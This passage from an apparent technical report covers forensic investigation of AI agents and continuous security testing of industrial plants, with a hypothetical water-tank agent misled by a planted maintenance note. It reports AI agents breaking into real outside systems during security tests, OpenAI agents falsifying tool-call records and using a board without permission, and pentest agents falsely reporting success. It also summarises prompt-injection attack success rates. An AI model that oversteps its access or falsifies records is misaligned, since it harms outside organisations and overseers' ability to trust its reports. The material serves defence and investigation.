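Few investigators can examine a whole AI system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that access determines what an investigation can establish, and distinguish three levels. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), training data and training process. Grey-box access covers the prompts, logs, stored documents and tool calls, but not the inside of the model. Black-box access covers only the inputs and outputs.

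| Investigator of the tank | Evidence | Possible conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant operator, grey-box | Agent trace, memory, notes, network capture and historian | A false note led to the stored conclusion, which probably led to the lower setpoint | Whether a flaw from training made the model unusually easy to mislead |
| Model provider, white-box | Weights, training data and any requests it kept | Whether poisoned training data or a model update made the low setting more likely | Who wrote the note, and whether the real water level fell |
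| Regulator, black-box | The reported change and the model's answers to test questions | The model tends to choose a low level when it reads such a note | Whether the same model version was running on Tuesday |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an AI assistant that steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider finds poisoned training examples and reaches a conclusion with high confidence, while the firm reaches one with medium confidence and the regulator with low confidence. In the tank example, the plant operator would probably have the best evidence, because the decisive fact, that the technician never wrote the note, is in the plant's own maintenance system. A provider could not learn this by inspecting the model's weights.

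A regulator could do better by obtaining the plant's records, although it would have to trust that they were complete. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that no standard procedure exists for getting evidence from a model provider. The EU's AI Act may give investigators more evidence from the plant, because it requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but its obligations take effect in stages.

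### Which evidence to collect first

The rule of collecting short-lived evidence first also applies to AI systems. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose this order:

1. The memory of the chips that run the model
2. The context, meaning the full text that the model received for one request
3. Messages and tool calls in transit
4. The working memory of the computer that runs the agent
5. Logs of requests and responses
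6. The collection of documents that the agent searches
7. Saved agent traces and the agent's stored memory
8. The model's weights
9. The training data and the history of how the provider made the model

A plant operator can rarely recover the first item. The context and the messages in transit survive only if the plant had already arranged to record them. The weights and training data last longest, but they usually stay with the provider. The tank's investigators would therefore begin with the logs, documents and stored memory. They should copy these before the agent's next run on Wednesday morning, because that run could change its memory and, if the agent restarts, delete the logs.

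Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer their framework as a starting point and have not tried it on a set of real investigations. The order is still a sensible guide if the plant adjusts it to how its own agent stores data.

### Missing reasoning, lost context and changed models

An agent's reasoning may help explain why it acted, but investigators often see only part of it. OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the provider sends. Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries, in some cases with an encrypted version that the investigator cannot read. The summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash were informative. However, earlier research found that reasoning models often don't mention the cues that shaped their answers, so even a complete record could mislead investigators.

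OpenClaw does not save the context, which is the text it assembles before each request from the model's instructions, memory files, earlier messages and available tools. Investigators can approximate it from file dates, old configuration backups and the transcript. In the tank case, they might show that the line about Tuesdays was in the memory file at 6 a.m. but be unable to prove that the agent's software included it in that morning's request. The plant could easily avoid this problem by saving the exact text of each request, since its own computer sends that text to the model.

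A provider can also update or retire a model between the incident and the investigation without telling its customers, and a test of the new version may be poor evidence of how the old one behaved. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped link between an action and the model version, settings and documents that produced it.

A partial solution appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove cryptographically that the model generated a given response. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. That is probably too much for an assistant in constant use, but it might be acceptable for an agent that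 makes one important decision each morning. The proof would show which model answered, but it would not keep that model available for investigators to test or show whether the agent's notes were true.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs

Stored transcripts can reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review the company began on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident involving its own agents. Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by publication had not detected the activity themselves.

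The search was fast, but Anthropic reported in a September follow-up that it had missed a group of transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this stage flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A plant with several agents could miss records in the same way, so it needs a list of every place where its agents store them.

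In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that they believed everything around them was simulated. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs.

In one experiment, researchers showed the tool results from the Claude Mythos 5 run, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence that way for only 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the signs, but during the run its reasoning usually explained them away or did not address whether the system was real. An agent's stated reason for lowering the tank's level is therefore a claim for investigators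 to check against other evidence.

Anthropic was investigating its own models, which is a reason for caution. But the September revision made the models look worse, and the company has given METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, broad access for its own inquiry.

### How replays support a probable cause

In a replay, investigators restore the recorded context up to a point and let the model continue from there. They can change one piece of evidence and see whether the model acts differently. A single replay proves little, because the model may behave differently each time even with the same context.

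According to Gruber and Hilgert, an agent can leave different evidence from one run to the next because the model chooses its words partly at random, the context can differ slightly as memory and other files change, and outside services may respond differently. When the researchers asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of recurring duties, so the same request left evidence in different places. Configuration files and folder layouts, which ordinary software creates, stayed the same across runs.

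Anthropic repeatedly replayed a run in which a model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. In July the company had cited this as an encouraging sign, but when researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The rate fell to zero when they replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one or made other details look fake. It rose to 100% when they inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the target was real.

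These results support the conclusion that evidence that the target was real influenced the decision to stop, and that the original outcome was partly luck. Replays can also distort what they measure. Inserting a neutral statement into the reasoning raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%. In longer replays, another AI model had to invent the results of tool calls, so the conditions no longer matched the original.

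Failing to reproduce an event is weak evidence that it did not happen. If a model does something in 5.5% of replays, ten independent replays have a 57% chance of never showing it. A plant that replayed its agent's run ten times and saw no unusual setpoint could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent had never issued one.

Investigators could test the tank's stored conclusion about Tuesdays by replaying the morning 100 times with it and 100 times without it. Suppose the agent picks 530 mm or less in 80 of the first set and in three of the second:

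share of low settings due to the stored conclusion ≈ (80 − 3) ÷ 80 ≈ 96%

The stored conclusion is then the probable cause of Tuesday's change, though Tuesday's run could have been one of the few in which the agent would have chosen a low level anyway. The calculation assumes that the replays use the same model and context as the original run, and that the stored conclusion never makes the agent choose a higher level. If investigators had to guess part of the context, they should repeat the test with several plausible versions, because a result that holds for all of them is much stronger than one that depends on a guess.

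### Logs that reveal tampering

Replays are useful only if the records behind them are genuine. An attacker who controls the agent's computer could edit the transcript so that Tuesday's tool call appears to request 640 mm instead of 520 mm. A hash chain makes such a change detectable by linking each log entry to all the earlier ones:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, h_{i−1} is the previous hash, the two bars join them, and H is the hash function. If someone changes an old entry, its hash changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who recalculates the chain will then get hashes that don't match the stored ones.

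The hash chain alone does not stop an attacker who can rewrite the whole log, because the attacker can recalculate every hash after the change. The log should therefore be kept on a separate server that accepts new entries but does not let the agent edit or delete old ones. The plant can also give the latest hash to someone outside its control, which is called anchoring. For example, once a regulator holds Tuesday's hash, nobody at the plant can replace Tuesday's entries without creating a mismatch with the regulator's copy.

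*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tests a system that combines these steps. For each action, the system records what the agent requested, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It also stores a hash of each document the agent used. In the tank example, that hash would show whether the note now in the maintenance system matches the one the agent read.

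The recorder links the entries in a chain and groups them into batches, usually of 100. It combines the hashes in each batch in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. It then links that hash to the previous batch and publishes the result on a public blockchain. The log's contents stay private, and the plant can later prove that an entry belongs to a batch without revealing the others.

To test the recorder, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial entries at ten different positions:

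| Type of tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% detected | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second, different history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, because there is no later hash to check it against. The second history was internally consistent, so only comparing it with the outside anchor exposed it. There were no false alarms. These results confirm that the design works as the mathematics predicts, but they do not measure how often it would defeat a real intruder, who might attack the recorder or its keys instead.

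The full system adds little overhead. It took a median of 48 microseconds per entry, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. At the assumed fees, anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network that runs on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

The structured entries also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for the relevant safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the correct one. The researchers wrote both the scenarios and the queries, so the advantage will probably be smaller in a real incident.

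Batches of 100 entries would be too large for the tank. If the agent creates 20 entries a day, a batch takes five days to fill, and until then an intruder who controls the log could rewrite its latest entries. The plant should instead anchor the log after each morning's run, which would cost less than a dollar a year at the same assumed fees.

A public blockchain may be unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. If the plant, the provider and the regulator can agree on a timestamping service in advance, using it may be cheaper and simpler than using a blockchain. A blockchain becomes useful when the parties to a dispute have no such agreement.

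### What a hash chain cannot show

A hash chain protects only the entries that reach it. If an attacker sends a command through a tool that bypasses the recorder, the chain will be intact but won't contain the command. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of software-based auditing. They suggest running the tools inside protected hardware that can prove which code it is running. This would make a bypass harder, but they have not built it.

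An entry can also be false from the moment the agent's software writes it. If a corrupted tool sends 520 mm to the PLC but reports 650 mm to the recorder, the chain will preserve the wrong number. After an attacker takes over the computer that creates the entries, the chain still protects older entries, but nobody can rely on the new ones alone.

Comparing the agent's log with the network capture can expose both problems. This works best if the network recorder and the agent's log are kept on separate machines with separate passwords, so that an intruder has to alter both.

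### The inquiry into OpenAI's agents

False entries are a practical concern. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an inquiry by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment for the work.

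The investigators' two main sources were about 1.2 million entries copied from a message board that the agents had used without permission, and about 1,300 agent transcripts with unsummarised reasoning. Most of the board entries were fragments of files, and about 63,000 were individual messages. By tracing messages to the agents that had written and read them, the investigators concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

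The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct approximate ones. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The results suggested that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although most transcripts had small gaps. A plant could check its own records the same way, by picking past setpoint writes at random and looking for the matching tool calls.

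About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified. In one, the recorded command should have returned "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". A hash chain would have preserved that false record. The agents' preparations for the falsification still appeared in their transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler cases.

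The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved. In this case the investigators interviewed nine researchers but could not run the main model, so they could not replay its decisions as Anthropic had done with its own models.

The amount of material was another difficulty. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to run AI analysts on it, which produced more than a thousand pages. The AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators checked samples by hand but could not verify everything, and they accept that the AI analysts may have deceived them.

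The investigators' estimate of how many agents used the message board is firmer than their account of the agents' motives. The estimate draws on two sets of records that they could compare. The account depends more on the agents' stated reasoning, much of which the investigators read in AI summaries.

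## Continuous security testing of plants, detectors and agents

Continuous security testing means attacking a plant's defences under controlled conditions, on a schedule and after each change, to try to find weaknesses before attackers use them. Many plants hire experts to test their defences once a year, but a plant that passes in January may have a new firewall rule, a retrained detector and a different language model by June.

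### What to test, and how often

A reasonable schedule for the water tank might look like this:

| What the plant tests | How | When |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed devices and settings | Look for devices that outsiders can reach, default passwords and unapproved changes | Weekly, and after each network change |
| Detectors | Run a fixed set of attacks, then let a tester adapt them | Fixed set after each retraining or new threshold, adaptive test every few months |
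| People's response | Stage an attack on a training display and watch what the shift does | Twice a year for each shift |
| AI agent | Put false notes into a copy of the agent's environment | Weekly, and after each change to its model, instructions or tools |

Device checks are the easiest to automate. The attackers described in the US advisory on Siemens controllers found targets through internet scanning services. Plant staff can search the same services for their own addresses without sending anything to the controllers.

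The agent needs regular tests even when nothing at the plant has changed, because a provider can update a model without telling its customers. Exercises with staff can reveal problems that technical tests miss. At Petro Rabigh, operators dismissed alerts about the safety controllers' keys every day, a problem that a test would have missed if it checked only whether the alert appeared.

### How much frequent tests help

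If a flaw appears at a random time and every test can find it, the average time until a test finds it is half the interval between tests, or about 183 days for yearly tests and 3.5 days for weekly ones.

Real tests miss flaws. If each test has the same independent chance p of finding a particular flaw, and T is the interval between tests, then:

average time until a test finds the flaw = T × (1/p − 1/2)

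| Chance that one test finds the flaw | Yearly tests | Weekly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 183 days | 3.5 days |
| 50% | 548 days | 10.5 days |
| 1 in 7 | 6.5 years | 46 days |
| 0% | Never | Never |

One in seven is a realistic estimate of the share of flaws a single tester finds in a large network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals attacked a university network of about 8,000 machines. Together they found 49 flaws, but each found only 3 to 13, about seven on average. The true share was probably lower, since all ten may have missed some flaws. A small plant with fewer devices might be easier to cover.

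A frequent test can be useful even if it is much less thorough. A yearly examination with a 50% chance of finding a flaw takes 548 days on average to find it, while a weekly scan with a 5% chance takes 137. But this assumes the scan's misses are independent. A scanner that cannot read a controller's protocol will miss the same flaw every week.

Most of the professionals in Lin and colleagues' study found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. A plant would therefore probably gain more from occasionally changing its tester or tool than from running the same scan daily instead of weekly.

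### Where to run the tests

Test environments differ in realism and risk:

| Environment | Main advantage | What it can miss | Risk to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Cheap and identical every time | How the process and the attacker would respond | None |
| Simulation or digital twin | The attacker can cause damage and try again | Errors in the model and quirks of real controllers | None, if it has no connection to the plant |
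| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real controllers run a simulated process | Sticking valves, worn pumps, the wider network and the staff | Damage to test equipment |
| Live plant | The equipment, network and staff are real | Attacks too dangerous to complete, and rare conditions such as a restart | Lost production, damage or injury |

Recorded data work well for a quick check after someone changes a detector's threshold, but they cannot show what happens when a tester lowers the tank's setpoint, because the recorded water level will not respond.

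*Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems* (Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama et al., 2026) describes a simulation built for attack and defence exercises on a fleet of small nuclear reactors. One AI agent inspects the simulated systems for weaknesses without changing them, and another proposes repairs. The agents have no connection to operating reactors, and people decide on any action that would affect how a system behaves. The simulation runs on an existing platform, ICSSIM. The researchers note that ICSSIM and a similar platform, ICS-SimLab, were mainly meant for offline experiments and producing datasets, so a plant that wants to test a defence as it reacts may have to extend them.

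Good results in simulation may not carry over to real equipment, as Blakely's tests on the sodium loop showed.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing narrows this gap by connecting real controllers to a simulated process, as in the *PLCBench* experiments. Zhou and colleagues took precautions there that would also suit a plant's own tests. They reset the controller and the process before each run and verified the reset, so that one attack could not affect the next. They limited the agent's request rate and barred it from management actions on the controller. They judged success from network and process records that the agent could not reach, rather than from the agent's own account.

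Testers should use the live tank only for checks they cannot do in the safer environments. For example, they might send one harmless read request from an unapproved laptop to see whether the alarm reaches the operator on duty.

### Emulating known attackers

In adversary emulation, defenders carry out techniques that real attackers have used and check whether their detectors respond. MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, developed a free, open-source tool for this with CISA, called *Caldera for OT*. The tool automates actions such as reading or writing a value over an industrial protocol, and links each one to a technique in the catalogue.

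The first release added 29 such actions for the BACnet, Modbus and DNP3 protocols, according to Industrial Cyber's *MITRE, CISA publish open-source MITRE Caldera for OT plugins*. A later release added 16 for IEC 61850, a family of protocols common in electrical substations, according to Industrial Cyber's *MITRE announces new Caldera for OT plugins with Profinet and IEC 61850*. Coverage of the newer protocols is partial. For Profinet, MITRE supports only device discovery and basic configuration.

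If the tank's PLC uses Modbus, staff could emulate a setpoint write from an unapproved machine to a spare PLC after every firewall change. If the test set off the alarm last month but no longer does, the change has probably broken something. This test would be harder on the controllers in the US advisory because they use S7comm, which is not on MITRE's list of protocols.

MITRE says that the tool saves time and money and makes tests consistent, but gives no measurements of either. Consistency still helps staff compare this month's result with last month's. Help Net Security's *MITRE Caldera for OT now available as extension to open-source platform* mentions another use, acceptance testing, in which a buyer checks new equipment before putting it into service. Emulation cannot show how well a detector would work against an attacker who changes technique after learning what sets off the alarm.

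### Testing a detector against an adaptive attacker

A useful adaptive test begins with a written description of the attacker. It should state what the attacker knows, which readings and commands they can change, and how many attempts, how much time and how much computing power they have. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who know everything about a model, those who can see its scores, and those who see only its final output. An intruder in a plant may not even see whether an alarm sounded.

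For the tank, testers might describe an attacker who knows the balance equation and the alarm threshold, can forge the level reading but not the flow readings, and has 100 attempts of one hour each. The attacker's goal is to lower the real level as far as possible before an alarm goes off. Testers can run this in simulation, where they can refill the tank after every attempt.

The result of a test depends partly on whether failed attempts can expose the attacker. An intruder who has stolen the detector and some historian data can practise on a copy without being noticed, while one who can experiment only on the live plant may be caught at the first alarm. Running the test under both conditions shows how much protection depends on keeping the detector secret.

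Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors does not offer real security. They also checked every successful attack by hand to confirm that it had not merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

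Testers should measure harm as well as alarms. Suppose detector A catches 95 of the 100 attempts, but the other five lower the tank's water level by 400 mm. Detector B catches only 60, but no attempt lowers the level by more than 20 mm before an alarm or the end of the hour. Detector A has the higher detection rate, but B protects the tank better if both raise false alarms equally often. Testers must also measure the harm from attempts that were caught, since a late alarm may come after most of the water has gone.

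### Repeated tests on AI agents

Agents and the attacks on them change quickly, so testing with an old set of attacks can be misleading. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo's assistant tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks and tried them on the others, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three environments they had not been designed for.

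Repeating an attack also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always have succeeded, so the agent must have resisted some tasks much more consistently than others. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because the consequences differ so much. For the tank's agent, a wrong sentence in the daily summary should not count the same as a wrong setpoint.

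That model is now two years old, so its success rates are out of date, but developers with far more resources have had similar experiences. Google DeepMind (2025) described an automated system that constantly attacks its Gemini models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the company reported that the success rate of older attacks fell from 92% to 18% with Gemini 2.5. An adaptive attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time, but adding a warning to the model's instructions cut this to 6.2%.

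The warning seems effective and easy to add, but the 6.2% may not hold against a stronger attacker, because Nasr and colleagues later got past two other defences based on instructions. Google DeepMind found that adaptive attacks did at least as well as fixed ones in 16 of 24 comparisons. Fixed attacks did better in the other eight, so it makes sense to keep running old attacks alongside new ones.

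By autumn 2026, some tests had become too easy. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from a public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their own AI attackers still had some success against every model they tested, and did much better when they could learn from earlier successes. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 35 scenarios when the attackers started with no known strategies and kept no record between scenarios, but only five when they added each successful strategy to a shared list. A plant's testers should likewise record which attacks succeed and use them in later tests.

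Kurakin and colleagues gave their attackers harmless goals, such as calling a tool unrelated to the user's request. A plant could do the same with a test note that hides a request for an extra reading from the historian. The test would show whether the agent follows instructions in its data, without moving any water. It may overstate the danger, because a model that complies with a harmless request might refuse a harmful one.

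The public competition has also become a repeated test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. In the round that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was much less common. A plant that runs a small model on its own computers can therefore learn a lot by testing it with attacks that defeated a leading model. Withstanding attacks developed on a weak model gives much less assurance that a system is secure.

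### What a clean result proves

Suppose the tank's agent reads 300 false notes and never makes a harmful change. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. With 300 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

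The rule assumes that future cases will resemble a random sample of the test cases. Attackers break this assumption by choosing the cases that work. Suppose one false note in 1,000 would mislead the agent. A random set of 300 notes has a 74% chance of containing none of these. An attacker who practises on the same model until a note works can then use that note on the plant, where it may succeed nearly every time, even though the share of notes that mislead the agent is below the 1% bound.

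Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon had no failures in 100 scenarios against weaker attackers, which would put its failure rate at no more than about 3%. But it failed in 13 scenarios when the attackers ran on Argon itself.

Changing the setting can have an even larger effect. VentureBeat, citing a February 2026 safety document, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the attack success rate. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A plant whose agent works through an operator display should not rely on test results from a coding environment.

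Testers can make the rule more useful by counting whole campaigns instead of single attempts. If 30 skilled teams each spend a week adapting attacks to the agent and all fail, the upper bound on a similar team's chance of success is about 10%. This bound is looser than 1% and far more expensive to obtain, but it is more relevant. It does not apply to teams that have better models the following year.

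### Automated penetration testing

Weekly tests by human experts would be too expensive for most plants, so vendors offer AI agents that attack a network and report the flaws they find. The Next Web's *Virtual barbarians at the gate* promotes one such product, XBOW, as a way to find and confirm exploitable flaws before attackers do. The article reasonably argues that yearly tests are too infrequent for systems that use AI, but it gives no figures for how many flaws XBOW finds or misses.

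Independent evidence is mixed. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source testing agents on the same challenges, in which an agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string. Eight of the 13 reported a false string at least once, and replacing the underlying model with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate the problem. Such errors are particularly harmful in continuous testing because an agent that falsely reports success may stop looking.

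The agents also struggled to combine flaws. Only 16.67% of runs completed the chain on a challenge that required several flaws in sequence. On another challenge, about 57% of runs identified a publicly known flaw but failed to exploit it. An agent that reports only single flaws could miss the route from an office computer to the tank's PLC.

More elaborate agents did not necessarily score higher. Two ordinary coding agents with simple instructions scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the specialised ones. Of six agents that consulted a library of security knowledge, three did clearly better without it, often because the library supplied information that did not fit the target. Peng and colleagues did not test commercial products such as XBOW, and they ran most of the comparison on DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. Newer models probably do much better, given how quickly models have improved on the UK AI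 Security Institute's simulated networks.

In Lin and colleagues' test on the university network, the best AI agent came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine real flaws, and 82% of its reports were correct. The comparison deserves some caution because the researchers developed that agent themselves, and eight of the ten professionals made no false reports at all. When the same agent ran on a different model, only 55% of its reports were correct. Agents from other developers did worse than most of the professionals, and some quit within 20 minutes.

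One version of the agent cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. That makes weekly tests more affordable, but someone still has to check the reports and supervise the agent. The agents also had trouble with graphical interfaces, which could be a serious limitation on an operator display. Neither study involved industrial equipment.

For now, a plant could use an automated tester for frequent, broad searches of its office network and keep human experts for the links to the control network. It should ask vendors for results on systems whose flaws are already known, including how many flaws the tester missed. It should check every success the tester reports against its own logs.

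### Hazards of testing a running plant

Even a careful test can disrupt the systems it is meant to protect. Lin and colleagues warn that a large network scan can slow or stop important services, much like a deliberate attack. Industrial controllers may be more fragile than university servers. Forescout's researchers permanently disabled a PLC while developing an attack on it.

Before any test on the live tank, staff should try the same tool on a matching PLC in a laboratory. They should run the live test when the tank is comfortably full, limit the rate of requests, and have an operator ready to take manual control. The plan should state what will end the test, such as a late reading or a level below 500 mm. Afterwards, staff should compare the PLC's program and settings with the approved copies, in case the test changed something.

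Agents that carry out security tests need closer supervision than fixed scripts do. Lin and colleagues had one person watch the agents at all times and stop them if necessary, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. Several AI developers disclosed in 2026 that agents in security tests had broken into real outside systems, so a test environment should have no route to the internet or to the working plant.

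Tests can also weaken a learned detector if their forged readings stay in the historian, because retraining on them may cause the detector to classify similar readings as normal. Staff should label the test period and exclude it from the training data.

During a test, operators may also dismiss an alarm caused by a real intruder because they assume the testers set it off. The testers should record the time, source and target of every action, and security staff should compare each alarm with that record. They should treat any alarm without a matching test action as a possible attack.

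## How quickly defenders can act on what they find

A security test or an investigation may show how an attacker gets in, but the weakness remains until staff fix it. Some fixes take minutes, while others have to wait until the plant can interrupt the process.

### One finding, from alarm to fix

The monitor raises an alarm on the Tuesday the tank's setpoint falls from 650 to 520 mm, because nothing explains the change. The operator contains the problem within minutes by restoring the setpoint to 650 mm and suspending the agent's account. Investigators then trace the change to the agent's stored conclusion and the false maintenance note that led to it.

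Once investigators have copied the stored conclusion, staff can delete it immediately. They also write a detection rule that raises an alarm if the agent relies on a memory with no genuine source. They test it on Tuesday's trace, where it should raise an alarm, and on traces from 90 ordinary mornings, where it should not. If it raises none on those 90, its false-alarm rate is below about 3%, or one a month, by the rule of three. They should also try new false notes in a copy of the agent's environment, in case the detection rule recognises only the original attack.

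The monitor works on copies of the plant's data, so staff can install the rule the same day. A fix in the PLC, such as a limit on how far the setpoint may move in a day, takes longer because it requires a new controller program.

According to industry surveys, defenders contained 60% of incidents within 48 hours (SANS, 2025), but full remediation often took much longer (Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025*).

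| Stage | Time | Survey year |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 41% of incidents within 24 hours | 2026 |
| Containment | 60% within 48 hours | 2025 |
| Full remediation | 22% took two to seven days, 19% over a month and 3% over a year | 2025 |
| Restarting the most critical facility | 27% of respondents expect to manage it within a day | 2026 |

Zorz describes the 2026 detection figure as a drop from more than half, but SANS's 2025 report says "nearly half", so the slowdown was probably smaller than Zorz suggests. The remediation figures combine several stages, so they do not show how much of a month was spent finding the cause, testing the fix or waiting to install it. Investigation alone can take days. The outside inquiry into OpenAI's agents included six days on site.

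Preparation seems to speed recovery. Among organisations that test their recovery plans at least once a year and fully include industrial systems in them, 46% expect to restart their most critical facility within a day. These are self-assessments, and organisations that test may also have more money and staff. Claroty, which sells industrial security products, discloses in its *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) that it sponsored the survey.

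### Why patches wait for a maintenance window

Installing new software on a PLC usually means restarting it, and the PLC controls nothing while it restarts. Suppose the restart takes three minutes with the tank's inlet closed, while customers draw 1.5 litres per second. The level falls from 600 to 330 mm, just above the low-level alarm. If the new program then fails to start, the tank is empty less than four minutes later.

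Engineers therefore test the patch on a matching PLC, confirm that the manufacturer supports it, prepare a way to restore the old version, and choose a time when the tank is full and demand is low. A plant that runs continuously may have to wait for its next planned shutdown. Security staff interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) want plant engineers to have a central role in such decisions, because interrupting a physical process has its own consequences.

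Waiting to install a patch has become riskier. Alspach's interviewees say that attackers can use AI to examine a new patch for clues about the flaw it fixes. The release may therefore help attackers find a way into any plant that has not yet installed it. Until the maintenance window, staff can block the vulnerable service at a firewall or allow only one workstation to reach the PLC. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that AI agents make it practical for defenders to write protections for equipment so rare that only a dozen units exist.

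### Forty-five minutes against six

Medairy and Turner (2026), in *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight*, cite research by their employer, Booz Allen, in which a traditional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval of a response. An autonomous AI attacker needed six minutes to take full control of the network's domain, the system that manages its accounts and permissions.

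The research was for Vellox Striker, a Booz Allen product that simulates AI attackers, and its result supports the kind of automated response the article recommends. We can't tell from the two numbers how many runs they summarise, how well the network was defended, or whether both times were measured from the same moment. They also describe a conventional security team and an office-style network, not an operator watching a tank. They are evidence that approval can take longer than an attack, but weaker evidence of how much longer it usually takes.

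Figures from real intrusions also suggest that attackers move faster than firms can patch. Medairy and Turner cite a ReliaQuest report in which attackers took 34 minutes to move from one machine to another, and four minutes in the fastest case. They also cite an analysis by Palo Alto, another security vendor, in which the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 1.2 hours, down from 4.8 hours a year earlier. They put the patch cycle at a typical firm at 10 to 14 days.

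How much harm a 45-minute delay causes depends on the attack. The attacker who adds 1.5 mm to the tank's reported level every second empties the tank in under seven minutes, long before anyone approves a response. One who shifts the level by 0.1 mm per second lowers it by 270 mm in 45 minutes, so a response could still prevent the worst damage. Faster approval would not help before the first alarm, which often comes more than a day after an intrusion begins, so for many plants earlier detection would probably save more time than automatic response.

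### An agent that decides whether to reboot a process

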